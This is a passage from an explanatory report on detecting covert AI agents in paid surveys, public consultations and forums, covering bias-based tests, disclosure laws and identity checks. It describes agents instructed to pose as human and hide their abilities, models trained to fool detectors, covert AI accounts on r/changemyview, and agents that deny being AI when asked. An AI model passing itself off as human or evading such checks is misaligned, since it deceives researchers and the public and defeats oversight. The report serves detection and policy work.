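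The metadata matters because real people can also send near-identical responses. Bot Mutiny notes that 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to an earlier UK consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, came from organised campaigns. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports that 26% of individual vapers' submissions to an Australian consultation contained text from a template supplied by an industry campaign. An Irish consultation on vaping collected no identifying information, and the Irish health department later said this had made it impossible to identify any response as fraudulent (*Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told*, The Irish Times, 2024).

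### What remains possible

A government or forum could estimate the share of bots in a consultation or poll by including a framing experiment, as in a survey. A consultation as large as the UK's would give a precise estimate, but it could be wrong because the people who choose to respond may differ from any survey sample used as the benchmark. The question would also have to be compulsory, since the vaping bots skipped nearly everything optional.

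The extra question would take every real respondent some time. People who came to give their views on vaping may suspect a trick or give up if they first have to answer a puzzle about a disease. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, commenting on the vaping case, warned that barriers against bots also make it harder for real people to take part. Varying the wording of the policy question itself would avoid the extra question, but it could distort the opinions the government wants to measure.

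Comparing views across accounts requires nothing extra from users. Agents built on the same model may answer more uniformly than people do, as the models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* did. On a forum, a moderator could also check whether one account argues for opposite positions in different threads. The Zurich accounts might have done this, because their software did not select posts according to a consistent set of opinions, but people on a debating forum sometimes argue both sides too.

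AI accounts can also post more varied comments than expected. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that these accounts' comments were less alike than those of a typical account, with an average similarity score of 0.157 compared with 0.258. The accounts were detectable by their volume and speed, but a search for repetitive content would have missed them.

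Detecting covert AI here reduces users' privacy, because the platform has to store and analyse everyone's posting history, and often their IP addresses. The r/changemyview moderators objected to the Zurich researchers' use of posting histories to profile people. Detection also risks silencing real people who copy a campaign's template or belong to a group that largely agrees.

Finally, a moderator could send a suspicious account test questions, such as the 17 probability judgments. Under the earlier assumptions, these would catch 90% of AIs and wrongly flag 7% of people. If the moderator tested all 10,000 active accounts on a forum, and 34 of them were AI, the test would flag about 31 AI accounts and 698 people. If the moderator tested only 100 accounts that already looked suspicious, and 20 of them were AI, it would flag 18 AI accounts and about 6 people.

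An account that passed the test could still be posting AI-written comments. A researcher reviewed the Zurich accounts' comments before they appeared, and could easily have answered the test questions themselves. Real users would face several minutes of unpaid work and the insult of having to prove that they are human. Many would ignore the test, as people often ignore strange messages, so a missing reply would be little evidence that an account was run by AI.

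## How long the tests last as models learn to imitate people

Every hit rate given so far was measured on particular models on a particular date. A missing-bias test can lose accuracy in three ways: developers release models that behave differently for reasons unrelated to detection, an operator tells a model to act like a person, or someone trains a model on records of human behaviour.

When a test loses accuracy in this way, it catches fewer AIs but still flags just as many people, so a growing share of its flags are wrong. Suppose 1% of respondents are AI, and the 17-question conjunction test catches 90% of AIs and wrongly flags 7% of people. Then 11% of flagged respondents are AI. If newer models commit the conjunction fallacy more often and the test catches only 30% of them, that share drops to 4%.

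### Models that improve for other reasons

The best-documented case of decay involves questions designed to be easy for people and hard for bots. For *Creating a Bot-tleneck for malicious AI* (2024), Rodriguez and Oppenheimer wrote nine types of question and gave a selection to 906 MTurk workers. To separate good participants from suspected bots, three coders read each worker's descriptions of four odd pictures, such as an ice sculpture of two feet on a sunny day. All three coders rated every answer human for 182 workers and bot-like for 171. Rodriguez and Oppenheimer also gave the questions to GPT-4 in October 2023.

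| Question type | Workers rated human | Workers rated bot-like | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the loudest, sharpest or most adventurous item | 99.7% | 48.8% | 100% |
| Pick the set of objects that has certain colours | 93.2% | 36.3% | 100% |
| Work out missing words in a recipe in an invented language | 83.8% | 25.1% | 80% |
| Say where a character believes a moved object is | 93.2% | 32.5% | 80% |
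| Say what someone sees from the other side of a partly blocked window | 83.1% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Count the items in a list that belong to a category | 87.1% | 10.8% | 100% |
| Find the solved or unsolved maze | 98.4% | 51.2% | 25% |
| Match a facial expression to an event | 99.5% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Answer a question that depends on one's previous answer | 98.4% | 38.3% | 100% |

GPT-4 scored 80% or more on seven of the nine types six months before the paper appeared. Models had improved quickly. In January 2023, GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, answered only 10% of the counting questions and none of the colour questions correctly. GPT-4 also described the melting feet well enough that the coders would have rated its answer as human. The researchers asked each question only once, so the percentages are rough, but the overall pattern is clear.

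There is less evidence about later models. Rilla and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that current models could solve the tests, but only in a one-sentence note in their reference list, without scores. The note doesn't show whether the window and maze questions, the two that GPT-4 failed, still work. Rodriguez and Oppenheimer expected models to solve the mazes once they could identify what counts as a solution.

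It is also unclear how well the questions originally detected bots, because nobody confirmed that the 171 low-scoring workers were bots. The researchers acknowledge that some of them may have been inattentive or had poor English.

Rodriguez and Oppenheimer assembled many of their questions from random elements so that the tests could be reused with new questions in each survey. This protects against a model that has memorised the answers, but not against one that has learned to do that type of task, as GPT-4 evidently had.

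A missing-bias test flags right answers instead of wrong ones, so a test that fails today may work on a later, more capable model. A test based on probability judgments, for example, would have worked poorly on the models that Zhu and Griffiths examined but much better on GPT-5. The reverse can happen too, as when newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. A designer can't predict from a model's general ability whether a test will work better or worse, and has to measure it.

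### Models told to act like people

To avoid detection, an operator can instruct a model to behave like a human participant. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested this approach with an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini. He repeated each main experiment 300 times, giving the agent a new fictional age, education, income and home state each time.

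The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials of 20 attention checks from the research literature, a pass rate of 99.8%. This is unsurprising, since attention checks mostly require a respondent to read and follow instructions.

The results for reverse shibboleths are more relevant to missing-bias tests, because the agent had to hide an ability. It declined 97.7% of these tasks, which included writing computer code in FORTRAN, quoting the US Constitution exactly and translating text into Mandarin. It attempted a calculus problem most often, but still declined it in 88.3% of runs, and the attempts came mostly from characters with postgraduate degrees.

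These refusals came from an agent whose instructions Westwood had already refined on questions designed to reveal superhuman ability and questions with open-ended answers. He left the instructions unchanged for all the other experiments, one of which could have exposed the agent as an AI. When asked for the capitals of all 50 US states, it got 74.8% right, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. It got 95.5% when playing characters with postgraduate degrees and 30.0% when playing those who had not finished high school, so it had adjusted its knowledge in the right direction but apparently not far enough. But Westwood ran no human comparison group, so nobody knows how many real respondents would score as high on the same questions.

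Two of his other results also look unusual. On a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking, the agent's answers had an internal consistency of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. On another questionnaire, about the desire for chaos, the agent never agreed with two of the statements, whatever character it was playing.

The agent could also often tell what an experiment was about. In a well-known study, people support a military strike more readily when the target country is not a democracy. The agent guessed this hypothesis in at least 84% of trials and exaggerated the effect. Its support for a strike was 34 percentage points higher when the target was not a democracy, compared with 9 points among people in an earlier replication.

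If a test uses a famous bias, an agent may recognise the experiment and give the expected human answer, or exaggerate the bias. We can't tell from Westwood's study whether his agent would do this for framing. One of his questions used the disease problem, but it asked only which programme had the more certain effect, not which one the agent preferred.

Other agents have hidden their abilities less successfully. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, commercial agents were given basic guidelines, including not to reveal superhuman abilities. A multipart reverse shibboleth still flagged more than 40% of them and fewer than 2% of people. The reverse shibboleths in Prolific's comparison wrongly flagged far more people. How well a reverse shibboleth works therefore depends heavily on the exact question and on whether the operator has prepared for that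 kind of question.

### Plausible people and particular people

Westwood's agent made up convincing characters, but *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* found that giving a model facts about a participant barely improved its predictions of that person's answers. These results can both be true because sounding like a person is easier than predicting how a specific person will answer.

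Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, and their age and education don't predict who gives which answer. A thousand agents that each answer yes 60% of the time would look like a human sample, but each would agree with a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). An agent that always answered yes would agree with that person 60% of the time, but a thousand such agents would be easy to distinguish from a human sample because none would answer no.

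An AI agent answering a survey can invent a person, which is easier than imitating a particular real one. If it poses as a 35-year-old nurse, the researcher checking the survey has no true answers to compare with the agent's, so the agent only has to stay within the range of what real nurses say.

Likewise, an agent passes a missing-bias test if its number of conjunction errors is within the normal human range, whoever it claims to be. The finding that personas don't improve predictions therefore gives a test designer little reassurance. Evidence that agents can't produce a bias at a realistic strength would be more reassuring.

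### Getting the strength of a bias right

Some 2026 research on simulated participants is relevant here, though it aims to help social scientists, not to evade detection. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments and ran them with ten models and four ways of setting up the simulated participants. One score measured whether the simulated data led to the same conclusion as the human data about whether an effect exists, and another measured whether the effect was the right size. An agent that showed a framing effect ten times too large could do well on the first score and badly on the second.

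The models' agreement with people was limited and inconsistent. Changing the set-up made a large difference, but adding more to it did not steadily improve the match, and neither did using a larger model. The models' results also tended towards the extremes, while people's cluster in the middle. Without human data from the same task, an operator who wanted a realistic bias would therefore have trouble telling whether a change had helped.

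Pilli and Nallur (2026) had more success with a single bias in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*. They studied status quo bias, the tendency to stay with an existing option, by having 1,100 people talk with a chatbot. Each person had either a simple or a mentally demanding exchange before making a choice, such as between two teaching jobs. The researchers then gave models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 each participant's demographic details and conversation. The models reproduced people's biases closely, although some matched notably better than others.

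These models had a record of what a real participant said just before choosing, which a covert agent inventing a character would lack. The study also covers a preference bias, a type that models increasingly share with people, so it is weaker evidence that an agent could produce a realistic rate of conjunction errors.

Liu and colleagues also mention a more direct method, in which researchers adjust a model's internal activity to control how a simulated person behaves. If that method could set each bias separately, a test for one missing bias would detect little. A test that measured several biases together could still work if the combination was unusual.

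### Models trained on human behaviour

Training can change a model's underlying habits, which instructions leave in place. The best-known model trained to behave like a person in experiments is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments.

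Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the actual choices of people whose data it had not seen, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for specialised psychological models. It outperformed the specialised models in all but one experiment.

The model could also generate behaviour of its own. In one gambling task, it earned about as much as people did and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. In another, where people differ in whether they plan ahead or repeat what has worked, its simulated participants showed the same mixture of strategies. This matters for detection because a group of agents that all behaved like the average person would vary too little to pass as a group of people.

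Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. Centaur still predicted people better than Llama did when Binz and colleagues replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, when they added a third option to a two-option game, and when they switched to logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training data. Giving an old experiment a new story is therefore unlikely to give much protection against a model like this.

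Rmus and colleagues tested how such training affects detection on three of the text-based tasks from their larger set. They measured the fool rate, the share of AI sessions that a detector classifies as human. They tested ordinary models, Centaur, and five open-weight models that they had trained in two ways. One version of each open-weight model learned from people's individual choices in the task. The other also learned to match the process measures the detector used, such as how often people switch after a loss.

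The last column of the table converts the fool rates into likelihood ratios, assuming the detector wrongly flags 20% of people. The detector's AUC of 0.89 implies roughly that rate for a cut-off halfway between the two groups.

| Models | Fool rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% to 8% | 4.6 to 5.0 |
| The five open-weight models before training | 11% on average | 4.5 |
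| Centaur | 44% | 2.8 |
| Trained on human choices | 42% on average | 2.9 |
| Trained on the measured features | 66% on average | 1.7 |
| The same models, judged on features left out of training | 39% on average | 3.0 |
| The same models, judged on a different task | 20% on average | 4.0 |

Training models on the features the test measures nearly ruined the test. The most successful model fooled the detector 90.5% of the time. If the detector flags 20% of people, it would flag a person about twice as often as it would flag that model.

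The trained models' average fool rate dropped from 66% to 39% when the detector used features that the training had left out, and to 20% on a different task. The drop to 20% is the best evidence that new tasks help the tester, but that rate was still nearly double the untrained models' 11%, so some of the imitation may have carried over.

Centaur's fool rate hardly changed between the two sets of features (44% and 43%), perhaps because it was trained on so many experiments and never optimized for particular measures. At least one of the three tasks, the Iowa Gambling Task, was a type of experiment in its training data, so the 44% is not its fool rate on unfamiliar tasks, which Rmus and colleagues did not report.

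These results come from three short tasks that a model can complete in text. They don't show whether training would work as well in a browser, where a model must also handle images, timing and mouse movements. The researchers also didn't train any model to imitate framing, anchoring or conjunction errors. It may be easier for an agent to pass as human on a conjunction test that simply counts errors than on a set of process measures, because the agent only needs to make enough mistakes.

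### Published signatures or new tasks

Westwood writes that researchers may find questions that trick particular models, but that progress is so fast that these are "likely to be fleeting". Tchernichovski and Jacoby add that detection research makes tests fail sooner, because operators can learn from any published set which behaviours to suppress. Removing the agents that a test catches also leaves those it misses, and their methods will spread.

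*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports more encouraging results for testers. Its tests caught six of the seven agents that independent experts built to evade them, and the designer of the seventh knew the tests. The study concludes that researchers should vary their tests and keep inventing new ones. Rmus and colleagues also suggest generating new tasks automatically, which would benefit the company that most of them work for.

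The comparison between informed and uninformed designers does not isolate the effect of knowledge, because the informed designer could also practise on the survey and improve the agent after each attempt. There was also only one such agent. Practice may have mattered as much as knowledge. If so, keeping the questions secret would not be enough, because an operator could take the survey many times and learn from which accounts lost their payment. Paying everyone and never revealing which answer caused a flag would at least limit what operators could learn.

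None of the tests in that study looked for a missing bias, either. The five that worked best examined typing, hidden instructions, browser behaviour and superhuman knowledge. Keeping a bias test secret may help less, because the biases themselves are described in psychology textbooks. An operator can learn that people misjudge conjunctions without seeing a designer's particular question about thunder and cloud.

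The agent that evaded every test cost $6.23 per survey for a payment of $1, so cost protects surveys for now, but perhaps not for long. If that cost halved every year, it would fall below $1 in under three years, and if it halved every six months, in about 16 months. Westwood's agent already cost only about $0.05 per survey, although nobody tried it against the same tests.

Any single published test will probably stop working, but new tests can keep an advantage if they are new in substance. GPT-4 got past Rodriguez and Oppenheimer's questions despite their fresh wording, and Centaur still predicted people's responses when a task had a new story. It may be more useful to keep the task and score something that operators don't expect, as the fall from 66% to 39% suggests. In a set of probability judgments, for example, a designer could count the conjunction errors but also check whether the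 other errors cancel in the way people's do. Nobody has tested whether an agent that deliberately makes conjunction errors would also reproduce that pattern.

### What secrecy costs

Secret tests make studies harder to evaluate and replicate. If a paper reports only that an undisclosed test removed 8% of participants, readers can't judge whether those were AIs or unusually careful people. Other researchers can't apply the same exclusions, so a replication might fail because the samples differed or because the tests did. Westwood raised a similar objection to Prolific's undisclosed check for automated software. Tchernichovski and Jacoby see the same problem with constantly renewed tests, because science depends on shared, reproducible methods.

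*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* was published in October 2026 along with its survey materials. By the paper's own reasoning, a motivated operator can now prepare for the tests in them. Publishing the materials was still worthwhile because it lets others check a result about seven commercial platforms.

A designer can reduce the conflict by keeping the questions' wording secret only while they are in use. The paper would describe the type of question, the scoring method, the error rates and the number of people flagged, and reviewers would see the questions in confidence. The designer would publish the questions after the last study using them closes. Westwood made a similar compromise when he released his analysis code but withheld the scripts that submit answers to a survey.

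This leaves replicators with new questions of the same type, which may not have the same error rates. A small change in wording can remove a framing effect in people, and a replicator who overlooked this would flag nearly everyone as AI. Each new set of questions therefore needs its own human benchmark. With 200 verified people and a false-positive rate of 7%, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is adequate for comparing groups but not for accusing individuals. Researchers who renewed the test for every study would have to pay for a new benchmark each time.

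### A schedule for retesting

Rilla and colleagues recommend continually reassessing such checks, ideally on a range of models, but they don't say how often. The timetable below is a suggestion based on how quickly the counting questions stopped working. The models' pass rate rose from 10% for GPT-3.5 to 100% for GPT-4, which was tested nine months later.

| When | What to run | When to change the test |
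|---|---|---|
| In the week before data collection | The finished survey, with agents built on current models from at least four companies | If the hit rate for any widely used model is too low for the planned analysis |
| After a major model release during data collection | The same survey with the new model | If the new model passes, analyse responses from before and after the release separately |
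| On the day data collection ends | The same agents as at the start | If the hit rate has fallen, use the lower figure in the analysis |
| Every three months, for a test in regular use | All current models, including some instructed to answer as a person | If the hit rate has fallen by more than chance would explain |
| Once a year, and for any new population | Verified people | If the false-positive rate has changed |
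| When the questions become public | Nothing | Retire the questions and write new ones |

About 50 runs per model are enough to notice a serious decline. If a test catches 90% of a model's runs on average, the rate in 50 runs will usually fall between 82% and 98%, so anything below 80% is a warning. Testing four models would take 200 runs, which would cost about $10 at the price of Westwood's agent and about $1,250 at the price of the agent that was never caught. Most researchers would pay an amount in between.

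The set of agents should vary in more than the model. Anders and colleagues note that some agents read a page's code while others work from screenshots, and a check can catch one kind but miss the other. Human help also makes a difference. In the seven-platform study, the tests caught every run of ChatGPT's Atlas agent when it worked alone but only 66.7% of runs when a person assisted it, although a flaw in the survey's design may explain part of the gap.

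People need retesting less often than models, but their results can change too. Participants who have seen many bias questions may learn to avoid the errors, and those who expect bots may answer more carefully. Either would raise the false-positive rate, even if the models stayed the same.

The designer should save the agents' complete answers from each round, with the model versions and dates. Developers withdraw old models, and a critic who questions an exclusion two years later will need to know how the agents of that time responded.

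## What the tests can do for disclosure rules

A test for covert AI could also help enforce rules that require people to disclose it. These rules appear in laws, study instructions and platform terms. Breaches are hard to prove because the only evidence is often a set of answers that a person could have given. Whether a missing-bias test can help depends on who has to disclose the AI and what counts as a breach.

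### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required organisations to disclose some uses of AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish between providers, who develop an AI system and release it or put it to use under their own name, and deployers, who use one. Providers must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is an AI. Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

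Providers do not have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI when this is obvious. The Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt, so it can't apply to an AI that others take for a person. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. Deployers do not have to label text if a person has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

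Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act adopted in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, but it did not delay the duty to inform people. Machine-readable marks might identify an AI-written paragraph in a survey, but a multiple-choice answer contains no text to mark.

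### California and other US states

California's law is older and narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the user also means to deceive that person about the message's content in order to promote a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes the law's definition of a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", so the law does not apply to someone who asks a chatbot for help with a few answers. It also exempts online platforms. A bill to amend it, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

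The intent that California's law requires may often be hard to prove, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026). Maine's law avoids this problem. Businesses must disclose a bot that may mislead consumers into thinking it is human, and a plaintiff does not have to prove that the bot misled anyone. Utah businesses must disclose AI when a consumer clearly asks, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. New York and Connecticut require companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user, to disclose that they are AI at the start of a conversation and again every three hours. Washington will do the same from January 2027.

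In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) count 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. These laws protect consumers who talk to a company's chatbot. Most of them do not cover covert participation, because it usually involves a member of the public using an AI to deceive a researcher or other forum users.

### How the laws apply to three cases

A participant who sends a commercial agent to fill in a paid survey has no duty under the Act to label the answers, because they are neither deepfakes nor text published to inform the public. The Act also exempts deployers who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, but someone who takes paid surveys every week probably can't rely on that exemption, because the Commission treats any activity that regularly earns money as professional.

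The company that provides the agent may have a disclosure duty, though. The Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange, typically in or near real time. An economic game against other participants fits that definition, but a questionnaire that a researcher reads a week later hardly does. If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people, the agent must disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with people is reasonably likely. It must also do so when asked about its nature, so a survey question about whether the respondent is an AI may trigger the duty even if the rest of the survey does not.

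Under California's disclosure law, a researcher might argue that the agent deceived them into buying a participant's services. But the law was written for sales and elections and doesn't mention surveys.

The rules are clearer for an agent that posts in a forum. The Commission lists AI bots on social networks among the systems that must be disclosed as AI. A campaign firm that uses one to argue for banning cars from city centres would also have to label the posts, unless someone had properly reviewed them and taken editorial responsibility. A private individual who did the same as a hobby would not have to label them. The provider's duty doesn't apply when a person posts a chatbot's text themselves, because readers are then not interacting with the AI directly. A bias test can't distinguish these situations, since the posts could be identical. California's law would apply only if the bot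 was used to try to sell something or sway an election, so it would not cover the campaign against cars or a government consultation on vaping.

Researchers who run undisclosed bots have the most freedom. The AI Act does not apply to systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this wording is still in place after the July amendment. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can distinguish an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment like the one on r/changemyview might qualify, although it is less clear whether a bot built on a commercial model counts as "specifically developed" for research. Research ethics and data protection law still apply. In the r/changemyview case, the university and Reddit imposed the sanctions.

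| Case | Article 50 | California's bot law | Best evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent fills in a paid survey | The provider may have to build in disclosure; the participant has no duty to label answers | Probably does not apply | A test of the agent itself |
| Agent posts in a forum | The provider must build in disclosure; a professional user must label unreviewed text on public matters | Applies only to sales and elections | Account records and a test of the agent |
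| Researcher runs undisclosed bots | Exempt if the system is only for research | Does not apply without a sale or an election | Not a breach of either law in most cases; ethics files show whether the study had approval |

### Asking an agent whether it is an AI

Westwood included a question that told people to type one number and language models to type another. The main model posed as human in every trial, as did seven of nine others. He concludes that simple instructions are enough to bypass the safeguards against models misrepresenting themselves. He ran these tests in 2025, before Article 50 applied, so newer agents may behave differently.

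Under the guidelines, an agent that gave this answer to a person would breach the duty to disclose that it is an AI when asked. That duty belongs to the provider of the finished agent. The Commission only encourages the developers of the underlying models to build in disclosure. Someone who builds their own agent may count as its provider, because the exemption for private use covers only deployers. In that case, the person responsible for disclosure is the same person who told the agent to pose as human.

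The question is still worth including in a survey. Suppose 20% of agents admit to being AI, roughly the share of the nine other models that did not pose as human, and one person in 1,000 gives the AI answer by mistake or as a joke. If 1% of respondents are AI, two-thirds of those who give that answer would be AI, compared with 11% of those flagged by the 17-question conjunction test. However, the question would miss the other 80% of agents.

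A regulator can also ask a commercial agent directly whether it is human, without having to find one in a survey. If the agent says it is, the regulator has evidence against a named company. Under the July amendment, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU and order the company to provide access to a system and preserve records. National authorities supervise most other systems. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

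The duty to disclose is therefore likely to affect established companies most, because anyone can test their products. If their agents identify themselves, casual users will lose the easiest way to have an AI complete a survey for them. The remaining covert agents will mostly come from operators who remove the disclosure. Those operators are also the most likely to make their agents imitate human errors, so the law may leave mainly the agents that bias tests are worst at catching.

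### Study instructions, platform terms and journals

Private rules can apply directly to participants, whereas Article 50 mostly does not. A researcher can ban AI in the instructions, ask participants to confirm that their answers are their own, and warn them that suspicious submissions will be reported to the platform. Rilla and colleagues recommend all three. They cite evidence that asking people not to use AI reduces its use, but also that up to 24% of crowd workers used it after being told not to. Enforcement seems rare, since researchers approved nearly all the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified.

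Rilla and colleagues also want platforms to prohibit unauthorised AI use in their terms of service and to offer refunds. Prolific has gone some way towards this. Its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises researchers double the cost of a submission, as credit for future studies, if it comes from an AI agent. The page advertises this as compensation for agents that the company's checks "miss", but under the terms Prolific pays only for submissions that its own bot check has flagged as low in authenticity. The guarantee therefore gives Prolific a financial reason to keep out agents it can detect, but provides little information about how many it can't.

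Prolific does not accept any other evidence, including a researcher's own suspicions, a "mixed" result from the bot check, or its separate check for text pasted from chatbots. A failed bias test would not qualify for a refund either. This policy protects participants from being reported for answering too logically, but it also lets the company selling the sample decide what counts as contamination.

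Journals can make publication conditional on proper reporting, which gives them influence over researchers that platforms lack. A useful requirement would cover what researchers told participants about AI in the instructions, which checks they used, how many responses they excluded and how the exclusions changed the results. It should also apply to papers that estimate AI use, since Westwood and Frederick's letter omitted even the questionnaire.

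### Bias tests as evidence

Bias tests have an advantage in enforcing disclosure rules because they use only participants' answers. Participants do not have to show identification, and an outside auditor can examine a whole sample without seeing the platform's account records.

Suppose a panel company promises a client that at most 5% of its respondents are AI, and the client gives the 17 probability questions to 1,000 respondents. If the test flags 90% of AIs and 7% of people, the client can correct for those error rates and estimate the AI share with a margin of error of 2 to 3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a panel with 10% AI from one with 5%.

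However, that margin assumes the client knows the error rates exactly. If more people on the panel know the conjunction rule than the client assumed, and the test flags 15% of the humans instead of 7%, the client will conclude that an entirely human panel is about 10% AI. The client could then accuse an honest company of breaking its contract. To prevent this, the client would need test results from panel members verified as human, and may need the company's help to get them.

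The evidence against an individual is much weaker. US civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not. A flag from this test meets that standard only if at least 7% of respondents are AI, and the share on a closely managed platform is probably nearer 1%. California's law requires that the agent's user meant to promote a sale or influence an election. Even a correct flag would not show that intent, or who provided the agent.

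A suspicious pattern could still help start an investigation. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach of Article 50, and the AI Office needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion to investigate. Dozens of accounts giving the same improbably coherent answers might be enough, provided there was also some sign of which company's agent was involved. The Office could then seek the company's records, which would be much stronger evidence than the answers.

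Using bias tests to punish people would also create bad incentives. Participants who depend on survey income and have heard that logical answers attract suspicion would have a reason to give wrong answers, which would especially damage studies of reasoning. Operators would have a similar reason to add human errors to their agents' answers, and an official test would show them which errors to add.

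Fairness makes this problem worse, because people accused of using AI need to see the questions and the scoring to challenge the evidence against them. Each contested case would make the test easier to evade. A secret test can help a researcher decide how to analyse data, but it is a poor basis for penalising someone.

### Identity checks and proof of personhood

Identity checks show that a real person opened an account, but not that the same person answered the questions. Prolific verifies participants' identity and still runs bot checks, since a verified person can hand a study over to an agent. Identity checks are useful because they limit scale. The Zurich researchers would have struggled to run 34 accounts on r/changemyview if each had needed a different person's passport.

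Identity checks reduce privacy. People may not want a platform to hold their passport details alongside their answers about drug use or sexuality, even if the researcher never sees their name. On a forum, a real-name requirement could silence people who rely on a pseudonym to discuss abuse or criticise an employer. Document checks also exclude people without valid papers, including some migrants and homeless people, who are already hard to reach with surveys.

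Proof-of-personhood schemes are designed to reveal less about a person. A person proves once to an issuer that they are human and have not enrolled before, for example with a passport or a scan of their face or iris. The issuer gives them a digital credential that they can show to a survey platform or forum without giving their name. If the credential produces a different code for each site, the sites can't use it to link the person's accounts.

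Much of the privacy risk then moves to the issuer, which may hold biometric data that nobody can change after a leak. Some people will not have a suitable phone, and others will refuse a biometric scan. A credential's owner can also lend it, sell it, or let an agent answer.

The Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could store credentials proving an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. These would make honest disclosure easier to verify, but an operator who wanted an agent to pass as human would not use them.

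| Method | What it can establish | Personal data it needs | People it may exclude | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-bias test | That answers are less error-prone than most people's | Answers only | Numerate and well-informed people | Agents that share or imitate the bias |
| Identity check | That a real, named person opened the account | Identity documents, often with a photo | People without papers or who need anonymity | The person can delegate to an agent |
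| Proof of personhood | That a unique person holds the credential | Documents or biometrics at enrolment, little afterwards | People without a suitable phone or who refuse a scan | The person can delegate, or lend the credential |
| Agent credential | That a declared agent has permission to act | Details of the person or organisation behind it | None, if people do not need one | Covert agents will not show it |

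For a paid panel, it makes sense for an intermediary to check identities once and let researchers see only the answers. A forum that depends on anonymity has more reason to accept some covert AI than to demand passports from everyone.

### What testers owe participants

Researchers who use hidden checks should mention them in the consent form, which they can do without identifying the questions: "Some questions help us detect automated answers. Your payment does not depend on how you answer them." The second sentence has to be true, and it removes the main reason to fake an error. Rilla and colleagues note that mentioning checks can deter casual AI use, but it can also raise suspicion, so the notice should be short and not suggest that cheating is common. After the study closes, researchers can explain what the questions measured.

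Participants also need a way to appeal any decision that affects their pay or account. They should learn what they are suspected of and have enough time to reply. Someone who did not make the original decision should review the case, and could ask how the participant reached a few answers or offer a short call. Participants should not have to hand over a full chatbot history to prove their innocence.

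Prolific advises against using its bot checks in studies that require assistive technology, because they may falsely flag participants. But disabled participants may use a screen reader or dictation software in any study, so researchers should ask about such tools before treating unusual clicks or typing as evidence of AI, and offer another way to take part.

Finally, testers should publish their error rates. Prolific describes its bot check as having "100% accuracy in testing" but keeps some of its checks and thresholds secret so that operators can't bypass them. Keeping thresholds secret is defensible, but it makes the details of the testing more important, especially as Prolific's comparison included only 125 people. A tester can keep the questions private and still report how many people and AI runs it tested, which models it used and when, and which groups of people it flagged most often.

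The outcomes of appeals are also worth publishing, because they show how a test performs on real participants. If a platform flags 60 people and 15 of the 20 who appeal succeed, then at least a quarter of the flags were wrong, since some of the people who did not appeal were probably innocent too.
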